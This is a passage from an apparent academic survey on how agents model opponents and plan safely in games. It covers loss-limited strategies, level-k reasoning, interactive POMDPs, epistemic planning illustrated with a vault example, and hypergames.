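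Here ε is the probability of harmful behaviour, not a limit on the loss. If the agent believes that ε is 0.05 and keeps the mixed strategy, its worst case is still −1.9. The concept doesn't determine which equilibrium the drivers should choose either. With ε below 0.1, "I go straight and the other driver normally swerves" is also a safe equilibrium, and so is the reverse.

An agent can still limit its losses in such games if it measures them from its own maxmin payoff. In the first section, the bank accepted an expected loss of up to 5 a round and made the normal offer one time in six. That was an ε-safe best response in this sense, with ε = 5. Li and Huang's check would need a small change, because the customer's best reply may not be the worst one for the bank. The agent would have to search for the opponent's reply that minimises the agent's payoff. With several opponents, it would have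 to consider their combined replies, and the worst combination may be so unlikely that the guarantee is of little use.

*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) proposes a method for two players whose interests are not strictly opposed. It has separate settings for the agent's confidence in a prediction and the risk it will tolerate. An agent can therefore trust its prediction almost completely and still risk little on it, which Jamroga's single confidence value doesn't allow.

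A loss limit also doesn't stop an opponent from exploiting the agent's willingness to adapt. A driver who always goes straight can teach an adaptive agent to swerve every time. The agent then gets exactly its maxmin payoff of −1 in every round, while the other driver gets 1. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) therefore also require that opponents have no incentive to use a strategy that holds the agent to a "fair" payoff or less. Their algorithm adapts to several kinds of opponent, but switches to a strategy that punishes the opponent when it finds evidence of exploitation.

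## Agents that model other agents' models

The agent in Jamroga's bank game treats a customer as a set of probabilities, so a customer who knows how it works can exploit it. Suppose the agent combines its profile of the customer with the worst-case model, using *n*/(*n* + 1) as its confidence, and a new customer accepts safe offers, planning to cheat on the first risky one. The agent makes four safe offers and earns 0.5 from each. With four acceptances on record, it scores the risky offer at 4, the normal one at 2 and the safe one at 0.4, so it makes a risky offer. The customer cheats, and the bank loses 100.

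This customer starts to cheat when the agent trusts them, whereas Jamroga's "malicious" customer starts at a fixed time. To predict when the cheating will start, the agent needs a model of what the customer believes about the agent. Those beliefs may include a model of the agent's model of the customer, and so on without end.

### Levels of modelling

Vidal and Durfee, in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, classify agents by the depth of these models:

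- A 0-level agent does not distinguish other agents from the rest of its environment. It learns from experience which of its own actions pay off.
- A 1-level agent predicts the others' actions from their past behaviour, without considering how they choose.
- A 2-level agent treats the others as 1-level agents, which have models of their own.

In Jamroga's thesis, a *k*-level agent models the others as (*k* − 1)-level agents. The bank's agent is a 1-level agent, and the customer who waits for the risky offer is a 2-level agent.

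Matching pennies shows what happens when both players reason this way. In this version, the players show their coins at the same time. The matcher gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and the opponent gets the reverse. Suppose the matcher believes that the opponent plays heads 70% of the time. Playing heads then has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a 1-level matcher plays heads. A 2-level opponent foresees this and plays tails, so the matcher gets −1. A 3-level matcher expects tails and plays tails too.

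| Matcher's strategy | Opponent plays heads 70% of the time | 2-level opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (1-level) | 0.4 | −1 |
| Tails (3-level) | −0.4 | 1 |
| Coin toss (maxmin) | 0 | 0 |

Deeper reasoning helps the matcher only if the opponent is a 2-level agent. If the probability of this is *q*, the expected payoff is 0.4 − 1.4*q* for heads and 1.4*q* − 0.4 for tails, so the matcher should switch to tails when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

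The coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against opponents of every level. A matcher who wants to profit from the 70% figure can set a loss limit instead. On average, playing heads 60% of the time earns 0.08 a round if the figure is right and loses at most 0.2 a round if it is wrong, whatever the opponent's level.

The choices also repeat at higher levels. A 4-level opponent expects tails from the matcher and plays heads, so a 5-level matcher plays heads, as a 1-level matcher does. An observer who sees only the coins can't tell the two matchers apart. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of how deeply language models reason about others. In its example, two agents have to divide a pool of items *q*. An agent that doesn't reason about the other proposes a bundle *s*. An agent one level up responds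 with the remainder, *q* − *s*, and an agent two levels up responds with *q* − (*q* − *s*), which is *s* again. A test based on this game would give the same result for an agent that reasons two levels deep and one that doesn't reason about others.

Albrecht and Stone report two findings on how many levels are useful in practice. Colin Camerer and colleagues used a model in which each player assumes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. They fitted it to a large collection of human play, and the average depth was 1.5. Harmen de Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents play each other at repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, and found no significant benefit from going deeper than two levels.

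### When a deeper model pays off

Vidal and Durfee tested their first three levels in a simulated market with five buyers and eight sellers. In each auction, the sellers named their prices, and the buyer chose one and discovered the quality of the goods only after paying. The quality of a given seller's goods never changed. A 0-level buyer learned how much value to expect at each price, while a 1-level buyer remembered what quality each seller had delivered. Vidal and Durfee ran each combination of agents 100 times, with 10,000 auctions per run.

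A single 1-level seller facing 0-level buyers had no advantage over 0-level sellers when all the sellers offered the same quality, because prices settled down. When qualities differed, prices kept changing and the 1-level seller won more often, roughly in proportion to how often the price changed. Vidal and Durfee attribute this to the 1-level seller's faster learning. It learns from every bid it sees, while a 0-level seller learns only from its own profits, so the 0-level seller's knowledge goes out of date sooner.

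The advantage disappeared when the buyers also became 1-level agents. The 1-level seller still assumed that the buyers were 0-level and tried to charge them more than its goods were worth. It earned less than a 0-level seller with the same costs and quality, which did not model the buyers at all. As more sellers became 1-level agents, they also competed with one another, and when there were more than four of them, a comparable 0-level seller earned more.

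A 2-level seller won the large majority of auctions against 1-level sellers unless its quality was much lower. But Vidal and Durfee gave this seller perfect models of the other agents, so the result is an upper limit on what a real 2-level agent could achieve.

*Learning in Multiagent Systems*, an introduction to the field, concludes from such studies that an agent does better when everyone else is exactly one level below it, but that each further level multiplies the computation required. When all agents use more levels, the system also reaches equilibrium faster, and an agent may then do best to play the equilibrium strategy. Some agents should still keep learning, because a newcomer could easily take advantage of a population that had stopped.

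### Probabilities for other agents' beliefs

A *k*-level agent assumes it knows the others' level. An agent that is unsure can assign probabilities to different models of the others and revise those probabilities as it observes more. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) develops a general method for this, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP).

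In an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the whole state of the world, so it chooses its actions using a probability distribution over the possible states, called its belief. Other agents appear only as random noise in the transitions between states. In an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), agent *i* has a belief over pairs (*s*, *m*), where *s* is a state of the world and *m* is a model of the other agent, *j*. The model can be simple, such as fixed probabilities for *j*'s actions. It can also be "intentional", meaning that it specifies *j*'s beliefs and rewards and assumes that *j* acts rationally on them.

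After taking action *a*ᵢ and making observation *o*ᵢ, agent *i* updates its belief *b* as follows:

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · *P*(*a*ⱼ | *m*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) · *O*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ | *s*′, *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) · *O*ⱼ(*o*ⱼ | *s*′, *a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

*T* gives the probability of the next state, and *O*ᵢ and *O*ⱼ give the probabilities of what each agent observes. The sum covers every earlier pair (*s*, *m*), every action *a*ⱼ and every observation *o*ⱼ that would turn model *m* into *m*′. The sign ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. Agent *i* thus predicts what *j* will do, what *j* will see and how *j* will update its beliefs, then compares these predictions with its own observation.

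Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent gains 10 by opening the door with the prize and loses 100 by opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which lowers its payoff by 1 and lets it hear a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. Two agents play at the same time. Neither agent's choice directly affects the other's payoff, but if either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door. A listening agent can usually hear a creak if the other opens a door.

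At first, agent *i* assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tiger being behind each door and knows that *j* does the same. An agent that uncertain should listen, so *i* predicts that *j* will listen. Depending on the growl it hears, *j* will then assign a probability of 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being on the left. Agent *i* also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The table shows *i*'s belief before and after it accounts for this observation.

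| Tiger | *j*'s probability for "left" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

For the first row, *i* starts with 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. It multiplies this by 0.85, the chance of a growl from the left if the tiger is there, and divides by 0.5, the overall chance of hearing that growl. Agent *i* now believes that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and that *j* thinks so too with probability 0.745.

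Suppose that the same thing happens again, and that *j* assumes it is alone and opens a door as soon as it is more than 90% sure. Agent *i* is now 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. It also expects *j* to open the right door with probability 0.70, to open the left one with probability 0.04, and otherwise to listen again. Agent *i* has a good reason to open the right door now, because if it listened once more, *j* would probably open a door and make everything *i* has heard so far useless.

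Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this approach with a POMDP agent that assumes the other agent, *j*, opens each door with probability 0.1 in every round. With one round to play, the two agents do equally well, but with two or three rounds the I-POMDP agent's expected payoff is higher. In one three-round example, the I-POMDP agent starts with no knowledge of *j*'s beliefs. After the first round, it predicts that *j* will listen with probability 0.97 rather than 0.8, which makes the growls more informative. However, a real agent would rarely know *j*'s payoffs, hearing and planning horizon, as this one does, and be unsure only about *j*'s beliefs.

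### Where to stop

If *j* also has an intentional model of *i*, then *i*'s belief contains *j*'s beliefs about *i*'s beliefs, and the nesting may never end. A program can approximate such a belief but generally can't compute it exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that a perfectly rational agent would need to model the other agent's model of itself, including this very reasoning. This leads to a paradox of self-reference similar to the one behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so the difficulty isn't only a lack of computing power.

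They therefore build the beliefs up from the bottom. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats others as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, and so on up to a chosen level *l*. If the agent considers at most *M* models at each level, it has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ POMDPs. With 10 models and three levels, that is about 1,000. Solving each POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a limited number of rounds and undecidable for an unlimited number.

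*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents a belief with a random sample of states and models. The sampled models contain samples of their own, down to level 0. Sampling reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but not the number of possible strategies the agent has to compare.

Stopping at a fixed level also makes the agent less safe. An opponent who reasons more deeply may not match any of the agent's models, and updating then only shifts probability from one wrong model to another. In matching pennies, a matcher that considers only opponents with fixed habits can lose 1 unit per round to an opponent who predicts its next move. If the agent uses more levels, the same problem recurs with opponents who reason more deeply still. Since an I-POMDP agent maximises its average payoff over its models, it has no guarantee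 against such opponents unless its designer adds one, such as a loss limit.

### Public and private news

An agent may also want a plan that is certain to work given what others know, not just one that does well on average. The logics of knowledge and strategy described earlier mostly treat an agent's ability to tell states apart as fixed, whereas dynamic epistemic logic describes how events change it.

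*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of three agents in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. Agent A has the key. She wants to find out which side of the coin is up and let B know that she has found out, without C noticing. Her plan is to distract C, signal to B to watch, open the box and look inside. Afterwards A knows which side is up, B knows only that A knows, and C still believes that nobody knows. C's belief is false, so Baral and colleagues use a logic of belief rather than knowledge.

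The vault from the earlier sections shows how such differences affect planning. Suppose the code is 0, and the guard knows this but the robber doesn't. An insider can give the robber the code in a private phone call or shout it across the room. If the guard believes that the robber knows the code, the guard picks a new digit at random before the robber can reach the keypad. Otherwise, the guard doesn't change the code. The robber knows that the guard follows this rule.

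Like the public announcement described earlier, the shout removes the state *one* for everybody. The phone call is more complicated because the guard believes nothing has happened. Logicians combine each earlier state with each event that could have occurred in it. This gives three new states here, since a truthful insider could not have said "0" if the code were 1.

| New state | States the robber considers possible | State the guard considers possible |
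|---|---|---|
| *zero*, call | *zero*, call | *zero*, no call |
| *zero*, no call | *zero*, no call; *one*, no call | *zero*, no call |
| *one*, no call | *zero*, no call; *one*, no call | *one*, no call |

The first row shows what has really happened. The robber knows the code, but the guard believes the second row is the real situation, where the robber is still unsure. The guard therefore leaves the code alone, and "enter 0" is an infallible plan for opening the vault. After the shout, the guard picks a new digit, and entering 0 would set off the alarm half the time. The robber then has no plan that is certain to open the vault, and can be sure of avoiding the alarm only by waiting.

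In general, each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and may have postconditions, which are the facts it changes. A new state is a pair (*s*, *e*) in which the old state *s* satisfies the precondition of event *e*. In (*s*, *e*), an agent considers (*s*′, *e*′) possible if it considered *s*′ possible in *s* and considers *e*′ possible when *e* happens.

The robber's plan can fail if its model of the guard is wrong. Suppose the guard has secretly tapped the phone. The robber still believes that the first row of the table is correct and enters 0, but the guard has already picked a new digit, so the vault locks with probability one half. The robber was right about the keypad, the original code and the guard's policy, and wrong only about what the guard knew.

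### Planning for goals about knowledge

In epistemic planning, a program looks for a sequence of such events that reaches a goal, which may be about knowledge. For instance, the insider may want the robber to know the code without the guard knowing that the robber knows it. The insider can achieve this with a private call but not by shouting.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a plan exists. Guillaume Aucher and Thomas Bolander published an undecidability result in 2013, and *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) returns to the question. *To Be Announced* (2020) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a limit on plan length. The phone call turned two states into three, and further private events can keep adding states to represent who believes what about whom. A program that tries ever longer plans will eventually find one if it exists, but may run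 forever if there is none. Limiting the number of steps avoids this because it leaves only finitely many plans to try.

Researchers have also found restrictions that make the problem decidable. Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) lists these results:

| Actions allowed | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Any, with two or more agents | undecidable |
| Preconditions only about facts, not knowledge | decidable, in at most (*n* + 1)-fold exponential time |
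| The same, and no action changes any facts | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with only certain types of action, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |

Here *n* is the depth of nested knowledge in the goal. For "the robber knows that the guard knows the code", *n* is 2, so the upper bound is triply exponential. The problem remains undecidable with two agents even if no action changes any facts and the goal does not involve common knowledge.

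The vault example is outside the decidable cases in this table because it has a precondition about belief. The guard picks a new digit only if the guard believes that the robber knows the code. Many situations with an opponent have such preconditions, since opponents react to what they think the agent knows.

In 2015, Baral and colleagues knew of only one system, DEMO, that could deal with everything in the coin-box example, whereas single-agent planners could already produce plans with hundreds of actions within seconds. Several epistemic planners have appeared since. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them, PLATO, which expresses the whole problem as logical rules and passes them to a general-purpose solver. Burigana and colleagues report that PLATO is competitive on benchmarks from earlier work, and its rule-based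 form also let them prove it correct. But a comparison with similar planners does not show that any of them can handle large problems.

Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, explains that most of these planners restrict the problem, for example by limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested. Some can then translate it into an ordinary planning problem and solve it with fast single-agent methods. Others require the user to write out how each action affects every agent's beliefs, and it is easy to miss an effect. Fabiano notes that existing languages for these problems can't fully represent trust, dishonesty and deception, which are very important for safe plans. Even the language of Baral and colleagues leaves out actions that correct a false belief, so in the coin-box example, C could not discover the truth later by looking into the box.

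Andersen (2015), in *Towards Theory-of-Mind agents using Automated Planning and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, considers agents that rank possibilities by plausibility and plan only for what they expect. He argues that a real agent has to ignore some possibilities because there are too many to track, so it must be able to revise its beliefs when one of them turns out to be true. For example, a robber who thinks a phone tap is implausible can plan as if the call were private. This plan is much easier to find, but it can fail, and revising beliefs won't help if the robber discovers the mistake only after the vault has locked.

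### When agents see different games

In the vault example, the guard and the robber agree about what each of them can do. Game theorists call it a "hypergame" when the players believe they are playing different games, with different players, actions or payoffs. In a hypergame, a plan can fail because of someone else's mistake.

In the earlier game of Chicken, two drivers meet at a single-lane bridge, and each loses 10 if they crash. Suppose the first driver visibly locks the steering wheel so that the car can only go straight. The first driver assumes that the second sees the same game and will swerve to avoid a crash, and so expects a guaranteed payoff of 1. But the second driver wrongly believes that the bridge has two lanes and sees no reason to swerve. They crash, even though the first driver was right about the bridge and about the other driver being rational.

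A driver who swerves still gets at least −1, because the maxmin strategy doesn't depend on what the other driver believes. It does depend on the list of actions being complete. In the bank example, the bank's model has three actions, but the customer knows a fourth, which is to use the safe offer to empty another account. The bank's maxmin strategy therefore fails against that customer.

An agent can also be wrong about which other agents exist. Singh and Khemani (2020), in *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that logics of knowledge usually assume that all agents are aware of one another. They add operators for whether one agent believes that another exists. Agent *i* is certain that *j* exists if, in every world that *i* considers possible, *j* considers at least one world possible.

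In one of their examples, *m* believes that only *m* and *f* exist, and that *f* wrongly believes in a third agent, *g*. Agent *f* believes that all three exist and know about one another. A modeller who includes *g* can describe both views in one structure and see which is right. An agent that has never thought of *g* can't write down this structure, just as the bank can't add a column for a kind of fraud that nobody there has imagined.

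Singh and Khemani also define updates for agents that join or leave. In their example, three unmanned vehicles each search their own list of places for survivors. If one fails, the other two must divide its remaining places between them. Singh and Khemani assume that both receive the failure signal. If only one did, with six places left to search, it would search three and leave the rest to the other vehicle. But the other vehicle would still believe the failed one was working, so neither vehicle would search the last three places. The informed vehicle can avoid this by searching all six itself or by first checking that the other has received the signal.

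An agent can also cause such mistakes on purpose. Singh and Khemani distinguish ordinary lies from lies about who exists. They illustrate the difference with the children's book *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse scares off a fox, an owl and a snake by claiming to be meeting a monster that it thinks it has made up. Agents that plan for the worst case are especially vulnerable to lies about who exists. If the fox thinks the monster is possible, however unlikely, its maxmin strategy is to run away.
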